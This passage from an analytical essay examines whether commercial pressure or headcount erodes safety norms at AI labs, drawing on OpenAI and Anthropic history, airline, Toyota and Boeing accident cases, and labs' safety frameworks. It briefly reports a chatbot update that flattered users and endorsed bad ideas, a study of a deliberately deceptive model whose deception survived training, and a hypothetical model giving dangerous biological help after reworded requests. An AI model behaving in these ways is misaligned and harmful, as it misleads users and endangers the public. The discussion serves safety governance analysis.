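Joining a lab as a group helps people keep their norms, whether those are strict or lax. Suppose security engineers with a commitment of 0.95 join a lab whose average has fallen to 0.6. In the worked example, an engineer who arrives alone ends the year at 0.79, while one who stays with old teammates ends it at 0.96. A lab that wants such people to improve its habits has to let them work together for a while and give them authority over others. Otherwise, they will either absorb the looser norm or keep their own standards without affecting anyone else.

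Strictness about one danger doesn't always help with another. Security specialists protect a model partly by limiting who can see information about it, but engineers can't question test results they can't see. Aircraft software can be tested against a specification, but nobody can write down everything a general AI model should and shouldn't do. French-Owen admired the Google veterans' libraries for being built to scale, but the veterans may have been careful programmers without being especially worried about what the models could do.

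Existing staff may also mistake strictness for obstruction. Participants in Weber and Camerer's experiment blamed the other firm's members for a clash over describing pictures. A lab's product managers could easily blame a former aviation engineer in the same way when she asks for paperwork they have never needed. She may lose the argument because she sounds like an outsider, even if she is right about the risk.

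A person's last employer is a poor guide to their norms. Kalinowski, for example, joined OpenAI from Meta and later resigned over the Pentagon agreement.

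## Commercial pressure told apart from size

Google became less cautious about chatbots in early 2023 while its staff was shrinking, so an influx of new employees can't explain the change. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". In January, Google's parent company announced 12,000 job cuts, and in March, Google launched a rival chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that the manager in charge of reviews under Google's AI principles had overruled colleagues who thought it could cause harm. The manager told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

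At AI labs, size and commercial pressure usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which one changes how staff behave. Comparing labs that had one without the other helps a little.

### Four kinds of lab

The table sorts labs by whether they had more than about 500 staff and whether they depended on customers or outside investors. Labs that relied on donations or a parent company's money count as non-commercial.

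| | Not commercial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenAI, 2015 to early 2019 | Anthropic, 2022 to early 2023; xAI, 2023 |
| Large | DeepMind, about 2018 to 2022 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 |

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later. Many outside researchers thought withholding it was excessive. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so the delay did not reduce its sales.

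DeepMind had roughly 1,000 employees by 2020 and still depended on Google's money. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules and cite evidence, but kept it as a research project. Size alone evidently didn't make DeepMind hurry. But it could be careless even without a sales target. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for an app that detected kidney injury. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules.

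xAI announced itself in July 2023 with a dozen founders and unveiled its chatbot, Grok, that November, after what it called two months of training. It advertised Grok's willingness to answer questions that other systems refused. A small staff of people whom the founder had largely chosen himself did not make the company cautious.

Anthropic was also small and had outside investors, but it behaved differently at first. It trained an early version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, when it still had only about a hundred employees, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. The founders and most of the staff were the same as before, and the main change was that a rival had released a chatbot.

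These cases suggest that commercial pressure explains haste better than size does. Founders' priorities also seem to matter, since they are the obvious difference between xAI and Anthropic. The comparison has a serious weakness because both non-commercial cases come from before ChatGPT, when nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make. A large lab without products might have been just as hasty in 2025 if it had wanted to be first.

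### How selling changes a safety decision

A rival's launch can set a lab's timetable. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed users, Sam Altman declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* reports that OpenAI paused work on ads, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Ads and shopping tools would have earned money, so fear of a rival can outweigh the wish for revenue.

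New models also lose their commercial value quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If a model earns most of its money in its first 26 weeks, and rivals' releases determine when that period ends, delaying its release by two weeks for more testing uses up about 8% of that period. In 2019, OpenAI could hold GPT-2 back for nine months without having to weigh this kind of loss.

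Usage figures affect decisions partly because they arrive sooner than evidence of harm. A product team can learn within a week whether people return more often to a new version of a chatbot, but not whether it encourages a few of them in a delusion. A manager who has to decide that week will therefore have a precise measure of usage but only somebody's misgivings about harm.

Computing power is a more direct source of conflict, because a chip processing customer requests can't run a safety experiment at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026. One week is a small sample, and a company can choose what to count as safety. If the figure is typical, Anthropic's other AI research gets nearly 16 times as much computing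 power as its safety work.

A lab's promises to investors and suppliers add to the pressure on it. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the company owes minimum payments on its computing contracts however little computing it uses, while many of its customers can leave at any time. A lab in that position has to keep growing, even if its investors never push for a particular release date.

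A lab of 200 people with the same contracts and rivals would face all these pressures too, probably more sharply because it would have less cash. Size may determine who gives way when test results raise doubts about a launch. In a small lab, the founder who signed the computing contract may also read the results, whereas in a large one the head of product can be responsible for the launch while the tester who has the doubts works three levels below.

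### OpenAI's record, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI became commercial before it became large. In March 2019, when it had about 100 employees divided into capabilities, safety and policy, it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and any further profit would go to the non-profit, which kept control. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When the future founders of Anthropic left in December 2020, OpenAI still had only about 190 people, so hiring thousands of people can't have caused the company's first serious split over how to build AI.

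OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so its commercial position changed far faster than its headcount. It still showed some caution. After it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it spent about six months testing and adjusting the model before release.

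In July 2023, OpenAI announced Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team, gave it four years to solve the problem of controlling very capable AI, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year from July 2023, the promised amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

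Four months later, the board tried and failed to remove Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That doesn't prove they signed for the money, because the board had explained itself badly and many staff admired Altman. But the 2019 agreements had asked employees to put the Charter ahead of their stake, and here the Charter and the stake at least favored the same choice for nearly everyone who signed.

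OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

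Sutskever announced his departure the next day, and Leike resigned the same week. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

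OpenAI said it would spread the team's remaining members across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on behalf of himself and Altman that the company had helped make the world aware of the risks, that nobody had a proven method for reaching AGI safely, and that OpenAI would delay releases if it needed the time. Fortune reported the following week that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised 20%.

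Leike complained about priorities and computing power. He didn't say that newcomers had outnumbered people who cared about safety, although OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff in a year. His account is therefore better evidence for commercial pressure than for the effect of size. But some of the computing power his team failed to get probably went to training the next model rather than to customers, and a well-funded lab with no products might also have put training first.

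On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within days users were posting examples of ChatGPT flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. On 2 May OpenAI published an unusual account of its own mistake. It said it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both gone well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because the trial users liked it. It began withdrawing the update after three days, and in its account described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

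In this case the testers spoke up and managers knew what they had said, but the managers gave more weight to users' approval, which a lab without users would not have had. Users also exposed the mistake, probably faster than a research lab would have found it. OpenAI promised to block future launches over doubts of this kind even when the numbers looked good. That October, according to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer and safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal is hard to reconcile with Simo's statement that OpenAI didn't optimize for time spent in its products, though a person can open an app more often without spending more time in it.

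Investors had also been pressing OpenAI to change its structure. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to invest much less if OpenAI had not reorganized by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganized in October, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on returns. The non-profit kept a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint the board.

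With thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars in revenue, OpenAI decided in late September 2026 to hold back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That decision doesn't fit a simple story of decline. The newspaper also reported that Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its stock-market listing amid mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak gives a commercial reason for delaying the listing, that OpenAI wanted to see first how the market received Anthropic.

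### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company and its shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

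Anthropic must weigh shareholders' returns, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Straits Times. The founders asked shareholders not to see buying shares as an ordinary investment, much as OpenAI had done in 2019.

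According to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that competitive pressure, the departure of senior people or its very rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it considers decisive to its success. Anthropic therefore lists commercial pressure and size as separate threats. The warning is weaker evidence because growing technology companies routinely include one about culture, as Google did in its 2004 prospectus.

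Anthropic was less consistent about whether safety puts it at a disadvantage. In one passage it described a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", and in another it told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Both could be true, since work that makes a model reliable can help to sell it, while a pause for testing still lets competitors gain ground. But a safety norm is tested only in cases like the pause, where following it puts the company at a disadvantage.

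The prospectus also gives a figure for business that Anthropic might have to turn away. Between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service, according to Fried. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from people who query Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. If so, stopping them would protect Anthropic's business in the long run but lower revenue that quarter.

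### Who can hold the company to its purpose

A public benefit corporation's directors may consider more than the share price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the reporter that directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner would still have had to accept his very high offer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest too. Enforcement is limited, however. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by a model can't bring such a suit unless they are also shareholders who meet this threshold.

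The trust has a nominal majority on the board, but it elects only three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders control those elections with 50.1% of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must approve that director's appointment or removal. The Associated Press expects the founders to control the committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* In a dispute with the founders, the trust could be sure of replacing only three directors. Gadinis also pointed out that the trust can't make everyday decisions.

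The founders will lose their special vote about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. The trust will matter more after that. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both should know a lot about managing risk, but neither made his career in AI.

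These arrangements protect Anthropic well against outside shareholders who want it to abandon its caution. They do little about commercial pressure from rivals' launches, customers' preferences or computing bills, which influences managers without a shareholder vote. They also do not prevent the founders from changing their minds.

The share price could also influence employees. A 1% fall from the offer price takes about $15 billion off the company's value and $50,000 from an employee who holds $5 million in stock. If a tester's objection delays a release, her colleagues can now look up how much money it seems to have cost them, which they couldn't do before the listing. Non-founder employees were allowed to sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

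### Does revenue pay for safety?

Anthropic has long argued that it can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes one such project, in which a team under the researcher Evan Hubinger planned to build a version of Claude that deceived its users and test whether standard training would remove the deception. In January 2024 the team reported that the training often failed to remove it, and that the deception persisted most in the largest models. A university could hardly have run the experiment at the same scale, and the result was awkward for a company that sells large models. This is good evidence that commercial money can pay for honest safety research.

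A second part of the defence is that safety helps labs win customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can understand and control. He is probably right for many risks, since a bank doesn't want an AI agent that invents transactions. But customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank gains little from a test of whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it may resent the delay. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the labs might rethink some of their guardrails as they compete with Chinese open models that will answer almost anything.

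Anthropic has at least once given up business to keep a limit on how its models are used. It refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company told investors that the dispute could make other customers hesitate. Its revenue still grew enormously that year, so the refusal shows only that Anthropic will give up some business. It doesn't show what the company would do if a limit threatened most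 of its income.

Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei also hopes commercial weight will help him influence the industry. He can point to a recent success, since Altman and Musk echoed his call in September 2026 for a slower pace. But Anthropic won't slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Its commercial success also puts pressure on the companies it hopes to persuade, because a rival losing customers to Claude has a reason to release its next model sooner.

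On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei claimed that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Before the offering, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, so it could survive a delayed release more easily than most start-ups. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, however, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

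Much depends on how Anthropic divides the money. If its research budget doubles and safety work still gets 6% of the computing power, its safety researchers will have twice as much computing power, but Anthropic will also have spent twice as much on the models they have to understand.

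## Safety in fast-growing firms outside AI

Anthropic warned investors that very rapid growth could damage its culture. In other industries, investigators have studied companies after that kind of damage led to an accident. They had better evidence than outsiders have about an AI lab, because they could read maintenance records, interview mechanics and examine wreckage. They rarely blamed growth alone, but their findings help explain how growth can make a company less safe.

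### ValuJet

ValuJet, a budget airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft. It had 22 by December 1994 and 52 by May 1996. On 11 May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold of Flight 592 brought the plane down in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fullest account is the NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592* (1997). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is an independent US agency that investigates accidents.)

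The fire began among chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and get very hot when activated. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami, had removed them from other ValuJet planes. Its mechanics signed paperwork saying they had fitted safety caps, but they hadn't, and a clerk sent the canisters to the airline without hazard labels. ValuJet had no permission to carry such cargo.

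The NTSB blamed SabreTech's handling of the canisters, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractor, and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. Rapid growth helps to explain the poor oversight, though the NTSB did not list it as a cause. An executive who joined in June 1994 found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth" and a head of quality assurance who could not handle the job. Early in 1995 he and the president agreed to add no more than 21 aircraft a year, but the fleet grew by about 26 that year. The NTSB concluded that by the time the FAA halted the expansion in February 1996, ValuJet could no longer properly oversee its own maintenance.

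ValuJet's apprentice mechanics worked with an experienced mechanic for about 18 months before the company considered them for promotion. But the airline sent its heavy maintenance to contractors, who also relied on temporary workers. Of the 587 people who worked on three ValuJet planes at SabreTech in early 1996, 442 came from labour agencies. About 36% of these agency workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with 66% of SabreTech's own staff. ValuJet had three representatives on site, two of them contractors themselves, and none had authority over the mechanics. Even if ValuJet had taught its norms well to its own staff, most of the people who worked on those planes would not have learned them.

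Some of the failures happened because neither company had taught SabreTech's workers to recognize hazardous cargo, but signing for caps that nobody had fitted broke a norm. ValuJet's own crews had also made worrying decisions. Instead of returning to Atlanta for repairs, one crew continued to Nashville with a landing gear problem and had an accident there. In a letter that February, FAA inspectors told the airline that it seemed to lack a structure to handle its growth, and that its culture might conflict with safe operation.

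The FAA had not kept up with the airline's growth either. Its Atlanta office asked for more inspectors, but headquarters' staffing formula did not account for fast-growing airlines and suggested that the office might already have too many. Inspectors made 1,471 maintenance-related checks of ValuJet, but the inspectors who oversaw the airline's maintenance never completed one at SabreTech. An FAA official named Harper testified that the growth was "breathtaking" and that he thought the airline was heading for trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). Three days after the crash, FAA head David Hinson denied that low-cost airlines were less safe than the major carriers, FlightGlobal reported. By June he had conceded that the FAA should have dealt sooner with the problems ValuJet's growth created, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*.

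The FAA grounded ValuJet in June 1996. When it let the airline fly again in September, ValuJet had no more than 15 planes at first, used far fewer contractors, and flew one version of the DC-9 instead of 11.

### Toyota

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. Its president, Akio Toyoda, took full responsibility before a US congressional committee and in his written statement, *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010). He said that Toyota had traditionally put safety first, quality second and volume third, but that these priorities "became confused" and the company had become less able to stop, think and make improvements. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota president apologizes at House hearing* reports his view that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people and organization, and that this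 caused the safety problems.

Toyoda said the company hadn't developed its people's skills fast enough and that its norms had changed so that safety no longer clearly came first. This was the president's explanation, not the finding of an inquiry. He may have had reasons to favor it, since he took over in June 2009, after most of the growth, and growing too fast looks better than ignoring a known defect.

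In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading customers about its cars' floor mats and accelerator pedals, and agreed to pay a $1.2 billion penalty. More training for new factory workers would probably not have prevented this. The deception suggests that norms had weakened among people senior enough to decide what the company told customers.

### Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the side of the cabin. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the plane didn't need. The plane had left Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

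Boeing's case helps separate the effect of new staff from the effect of size, because the company was replacing people it had lost. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, it cut production and stopped replacing departing staff, and it lost more experienced workers during the pandemic. It hired more than 4,000 people in Washington state in 2022 and 6,600 in 2023, but still had fewer employees than in 2019, according to The Spokesman-Review. A union official told investigators that in early 2023, two-thirds of the workers at Renton had less than two years' experience with Boeing, the Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported. The loss of skill was even greater at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage. One of its executives said that 5% of its factory staff had experience with sheet metal in 2024, down from 95% five years earlier, according to Fortune (2024).

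The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traced how the door plug's bolts went missing. In September 2023 a Boeing worker opened the plug so that Spirit's mechanics could reach damaged rivets. Company rules required a "removal record", which would have listed the bolts to refit and triggered an inspection, but nobody created one. The next day somebody closed the plug without the bolts when no one from the door team was on duty. The employee who usually opened these plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and was on leave both days. The other four door workers investigators interviewed had each been on the job for less than two years and had never opened a plug.

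Those four workers knew about removal records, because all of them had made one before. The day before the plug was opened, someone wrote in the factory's work log that any removal would need a record first. But the instructions for deciding when to make one ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than rules. For at least ten years, Boeing had struggled to get staff to follow them, so the problem began before the experienced workers left. Their departure probably made it more dangerous, because it left fewer people who could manage without clear instructions.

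The NTSB also found signs of weak norms. Fifteen people from the production line, including managers and contractors, couldn't explain Boeing's safety policy, and most took "safety culture" to mean protecting workers from injury. According to WUTC (2024), one worker called the company's safety culture "garbage", and others described intense pressure to rush. In the NTSB's summary of its interviews, however, most of the workers who mentioned pressure didn't consider it excessive. The investigators never found out who opened the plug. Perhaps nobody remembered such a small job, but a few employees also said they feared reprisals for reporting problems.

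The NTSB criticized Boeing for not assessing the risk of relying on less experienced workers, but in its view a fairly inexperienced workforce can still meet safety standards if it has thorough training, clear instructions and effective oversight. At Renton, new door workers learned by shadowing colleagues, with no list of tasks to master and no record of what they had learned. The NTSB pointed out that this method also lets trainers pass on bad habits. After the accident, Boeing added 300 hours of instruction, tested recent hires and brought back retired workers to help with training.

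### Injuries among new workers

Accident reports can't show how often growth goes badly, because investigators rarely visit companies where nothing has gone wrong. Studies of workplace injuries cover many more companies and workers. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* cites early US government data in which both the number of injuries and the rate per worker were highest in the first three months of a job. It also cites a study of more than 86,000 mining injuries between 1995 and 2004. Workers in their first year had 28% of the injuries, and those in their second through fifth years had 33%. The study gives shares of injuries, not rates, so part of the difference may come from how many miners were new. But the risk would be equal only if there were about 3.4 times as many miners in their first year as in each of the next four years, on average.

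Injury risk may peak even earlier. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a 2026 review, cites a South Korean study in which accidents were most frequent among workers with less than a month's experience.

It is harder to tell why new workers get hurt. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Job tenure and work injuries* that many people change employers but keep doing the same kind of work, so a new employee may not be new to the job. If someone with ten years' experience has more accidents after changing companies, the cause is probably not a lack of basic skill. She may not know the site or what her new colleagues expect of her. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience*, a study of mine workers, separates these kinds of experience for that reason, and reports that even the largest reviews of the evidence have had mixed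 results.

Interviews with apprentices in Canada, described in the 2026 review, are one clue that norms matter too. The apprentices often ignored safety rules to meet production demands unless experienced colleagues showed them how to work safely and still get the job done. They had learned the rules, but they also needed to see people follow them when the work was urgent.

A company that hires quickly can have a higher injury rate even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose people in their first three months have three times the injury rate of everyone else. As in the mentoring example, they make up about 5% of a company that grows by 10% a year and 26% of one that triples. The company that triples would have an injury rate 38% higher than the slower-growing one. That excess would disappear a few months after hiring slowed, whereas weakened safety norms could take years to recover.

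Researchers have studied new workers much more than growing companies. Reported injuries tend to rise in economic booms, when companies hire the most, but hiring may not be the cause. The economists Jan Boone and Jan van Ours argued in 2006 that workers may report fewer of their injuries in a recession because they are afraid of losing their jobs.

### Fast growth without more accidents

The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme is probably the best counterexample. The Navy commissioned its first nuclear submarine in 1954, and between 1959 and 1967 it added 41 that carried ballistic missiles, along with many others. It says it has never had a reactor accident. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the programme for three decades, personally interviewed the officers who applied. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and another six running a reactor on land before they served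 on a submarine.

The rest of the submarine was less well protected. In 1963 the USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board, and a naval inquiry thought a burst pipe had probably started the disaster. The Navy then introduced strict checks on the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface, and it has lost no submarine that passed them. So the Navy grew quickly and safely where it had chosen and trained people unusually carefully, but it took similar care with the rest of the submarine only after the Thresher sank. Rickover interviewed only the people who would be responsible for reactors. Anthropic's founders couldn't interview everyone the company now hires, but they could interview those who will control training runs and releases.

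Some airlines also grew quickly without a fatal crash. JetBlue started in 2000 with new planes, used a single type until 2005, and had about 90 planes by the end of that year. ValuJet merged with another airline in 1997, took the name AirTran, gradually replaced its old DC-9s with new planes, and expanded for more than a decade without another fatal crash. AviationPros reported that ten years after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, most low-fare airlines still planned to grow aggressively.

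Simpler fleets make maintenance easier to teach and check, and the FAA required something similar when it let ValuJet fly again. But a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because fatal accidents on large US airlines were so rare by then that an airline with several times the average risk would probably still have gone years without one.

### How AI labs differ

A miner who makes a mistake may get hurt the same day, which probably helps explain why newcomers learn quickly. An engineer at an AI lab who skips a test usually isn't hurt herself, and any harm to others may come months later, so she could repeat the mistake for years without learning that it mattered.

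Harm from AI is also harder to trace to a particular decision. The NTSB could establish when somebody had closed the door plug because Boeing staff had sent one another a photograph of it, which showed three of the bolt positions empty. When a chatbot's advice contributes to a fraud or a suicide, investigators have to separate its influence from everything else happening in someone's life. Even if they can, the decision that mattered may be one of many made during the model's training.

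Airlines can measure fatal accidents per flight, and employers can measure injuries per hour worked. AI has no equivalent measure. People collect reports of AI incidents, but reports could rise because the models have become more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because journalists are paying more attention. Researchers therefore can't yet compare a lab's safety record before and after it triples its staff, as they could with a mine.

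The dangers in aviation are better known than those in AI. Before the crash of Flight 592, the FAA knew of five fires that oxygen generators had started since 1986, and an instructor could have explained the risk to a SabreTech clerk in an hour. AI labs can teach newcomers about known dangers, but they also depend on people reporting strange results that their training didn't cover. Many of the labs' new engineers already know their trade, unlike Boeing's and Spirit's recent hires, so labs probably have less trouble with a lack of basic skill and more with newcomers' reluctance to speak up.

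## Formal safety process as a substitute for shared norms

Boeing had a written rule that should have caught the missing bolts, but nobody created the record that would have triggered an inspection. AI labs have been adopting similar rules as they grow. In a professionalized lab, a named officer is responsible for decisions once made by whoever was in the room, and written thresholds define in advance what counts as too dangerous. Sign-offs and records make it harder to skip a step unnoticed. Internal reporting channels let staff go around a manager who won't listen, and outside audits let people with no stake in a launch check the work.

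### One release at 100 people and at 5,000

Suppose again that a lab plans to release a model on Thursday, and that on Tuesday a tester gets it to give dangerous biological help by rewording her request. If the lab has 100 people, she knows who decides on releases and can walk over to him. She tells him even though she has seen the problem only a few times. He postpones the launch because he worries about the same things she does, and the head of product grumbles but doesn't ask her for proof, though no document tells any of the three to act this way.

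In a lab of 5,000 people, an employee with a safety concern may never have met the person who decides what to do about it, and that person may have joined last month from a shopping app company. The lab therefore has to set up formal processes for most of what staff at a smaller lab would do unprompted.

| Step | Norm at 100 people | Procedure at 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | The tester gets curious | The test plan requires a set number of reworded requests |
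| Judging it | She and the founder talk it over | A written threshold defines how many successes are too many |
| Deciding | The founder postpones the launch | An officer outside the product team must sign first |
| Disagreeing | Everyone hears the argument | The tester can report a breach to someone other than the officer |
| Checking later | People remember | An outside reviewer reads the file |

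The procedure works even if the officer finds the tester tiresome, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the lab must add safeguards if the model gives dangerous help in at least five of 100 attempts. A model that helps exactly 5% of the time will help four or fewer times in about 44% of such tests, and the lab will then release it as planned, with every approval. The founder of the small lab might have waited anyway after hearing that the model had helped four times. A large lab still needs officers who would worry about a result just below the threshold.

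### The labs' frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in February 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both are co-founders who would presumably have shared the lab's safety norms without the formal role.

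Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on its models, and a separate group of staff criticizes it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar dangers.

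Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. They must also be able to take a complaint about the officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns, a protection that OpenAI's departing employees lacked until May 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026), which should help a tester who isn't sure what she has seen.

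OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several functions recommends safeguards, but the company's top executives can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those executives and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

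Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", beyond which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The lab tests models often enough to get a warning before they reach one. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of the company's governance bodies must find the case adequate before general release. In the 2025 versions, Google described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would reduce the danger much less if only one company adopted them.

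Governments have started to make these voluntary documents mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require similar frameworks and faster incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Dario Amodei has proposed a stricter federal law with "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organizations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

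### What a written process can do

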